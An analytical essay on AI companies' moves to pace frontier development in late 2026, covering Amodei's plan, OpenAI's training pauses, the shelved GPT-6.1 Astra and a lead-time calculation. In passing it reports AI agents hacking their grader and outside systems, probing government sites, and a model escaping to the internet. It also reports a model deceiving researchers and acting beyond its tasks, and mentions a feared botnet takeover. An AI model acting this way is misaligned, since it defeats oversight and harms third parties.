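By early September, Pachocki was also asking for the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported this hope alongside OpenAI's account of how AI was speeding up its research. Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which contained the most complete plan so far.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

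His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company lets in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

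According to ABC News, Amodei thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Embedded evaluators are the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed to on its own. The company gives up some secrecy and staff time to host them, but they don't slow its model development. The steps that would slow Anthropic down depend on other companies or governments, so the plan itself was not costly restraint.

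Three rivals endorsed Dario Amodei's proposal within nine hours of its publication on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

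The endorsements required no immediate sacrifice, and political pressure gave companies another good reason to make them. Members of Congress were pressing for action on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that companies may have had no other way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

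Altman did announce one sacrifice that weekend. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Waiting could cost OpenAI money and let Anthropic go public first. But OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems, so it might have wanted to wait anyway, and it is hard to say how much of the decision was restraint.

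### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two weeks after Sacks's dare, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a more immediate cause, which was that one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access.

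OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline training environments and the use of its strongest models to look for ways out of them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models the same day. OpenAI had therefore given up about four weeks of work on them. It may have kept pretraining other models throughout, since the restart announcement concerned RL.

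OpenAI's second pause does better on the checks than its first. The company announced it at the start, so its rivals knew they could get ahead. By stopping internal use, it also gave up some of the help its best models were giving its researchers. But the immediate cause was still a flaw in its own security, and the company alone decided when it had fixed it.

On September 28, a few days into the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reporting that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected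 it to work much better without human help.

OpenAI's decision to give up a launch because of its own tests is probably the clearest case of costly restraint that autumn. The model was close to release, and rivals were eager for OpenAI's customers. On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it.

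The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI had other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers might also have disliked an agent that ignored its instructions.

### Whether rivals slowed down

No rival appears to have announced a matching pause while OpenAI's lasted. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, but that was after OpenAI had resumed training. Other companies may have slowed down without announcing it, but OpenAI could not have known.

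By November the releases had resumed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, according to its *Safety* news page, 13 days after it restarted training. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have left OpenAI without a better general model for a month or two. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18 that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That may well be true, but the gap between models was still short enough that few customers would have had time to switch.

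On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on AI. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they said that OpenAI's pause had hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. Under shared rules, each company would have a clearer idea of what its rivals had to do when deciding whether to continue. In September, OpenAI's managers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google would have stopped after the same security failure, or whether either would have released a model that behaved like GPT-6.1.

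OpenAI faced the same problem as company A in the assurance game, but it held back without being confident that others would too. It may have expected to gain from pausing even if nobody followed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. A company can also face lawsuits and investigations if an agent it built breaks into government websites.

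### How long the others would take to catch up

Even if every American company slowed down, many developers would be outside the agreement. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Developers of open-weight models are also mostly outside the current talks, and a new company could hire researchers frustrated by a slowdown elsewhere. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow by more than that, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

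Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between about 4 and 14 months. Suppose the lead is L months, meaning that the followers need L months at their normal pace to reach where the leaders are today. Suppose also that both groups normally advance at the same pace. If the leaders slow to a fraction f of that pace and the followers continue at a fraction g, the followers catch up after

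L / (g − f) months.

By then the leaders are (1 − f) × L / (g − f) months behind where they would have been without slowing down. This is the extra time for safety work that the slowdown has bought. With a lead of seven months, the results are:

| Leaders' pace | Catch-up time if followers keep their full pace | Time bought | Catch-up time if followers slow to three-quarters | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
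| Stopped | 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 7 months | Never | No limit |

If the followers keep their full pace, the leaders can gain no more time than the length of their lead, however gradually they slow down. A seven-month lead is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Epoch's estimate ranges from 4 to 14 months, so only an unusually large lead would be enough.

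The followers might slow down too, because they would have less to copy from the leaders. If they slowed to three-quarters of their pace while the leaders slowed to half, the time gained would double to 14 months. Better protection against theft and tighter controls on chip exports would also increase the time gained.

Seven months may be the wrong starting point for other reasons. Epoch compared released models, so the real lead is longer if American companies keep stronger ones in-house. The lead may also have grown since the summer, if AI is speeding up research more at the leading American companies than elsewhere. But followers could start automating their own research during a slowdown and catch up sooner. On these figures, a slowdown to half pace seems possible for about a year, but a slowdown of several years would need China's cooperation or a much smaller reduction in speed.

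Developers that trail the American companies can enable misuse without overtaking them, by releasing an open-weight model that can do what those companies were holding back.

### Share sales and the president

Investors also give the companies reasons to hurry. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for public share sales that could value them at around a trillion dollars. If a long pause cut such a valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $10 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also points to OpenAI's spending as an incentive to keep releasing products. A share sale can sometimes encourage caution, because investors dislike scandals too, but they can't see the benefit of avoiding a disaster the way they can see quarterly revenue.

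President Trump opposed a slowdown. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, according to Condon. He and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and a few days later he signed the White House Accord. Neither agreement included a request that companies develop AI more slowly.

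OpenAI paused the same week despite Trump's opposition, and a company needs no permission to delay its own model. His opposition matters more for the later steps of Amodei's plan, because companies want government help with antitrust law before they agree on a speed limit, and only governments can negotiate with China. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would require collective action by companies together with government measures that "shift incentives".

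### Whether pacing can hold

Amodei argues that companies and countries would give up relatively little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could greatly improve safety. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with enough to deter the other. If everyone slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and each company still has better models to sell every year. OpenAI's experience gives his argument some support. It stopped for four weeks and abandoned a model, but was still releasing new ones in November.

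One weakness of the comparison with missiles is that satellites could count silos, while companies can't yet see how fast their rivals are training. A small advantage may also matter more than Amodei suggests if AI is building its own successors.

Most of the evidence from 2026 supports those who doubt that pacing can last. Each training pause was short, followed an incident, and ended when the company itself was satisfied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, credited the employees' statement for the pauses but asked companies to act before an accident next time.

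No company has tried longer restraint, so the doubters can't show that it would fail. The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks despite competition when its own systems are out of control. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year over a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it and would mostly hurt other people. Anthropic could provide better evidence in January if it still isn't satisfied with its safeguards and extends the delay of its next model while OpenAI and Google keep releasing theirs. It would then have to give up customers as well as time.
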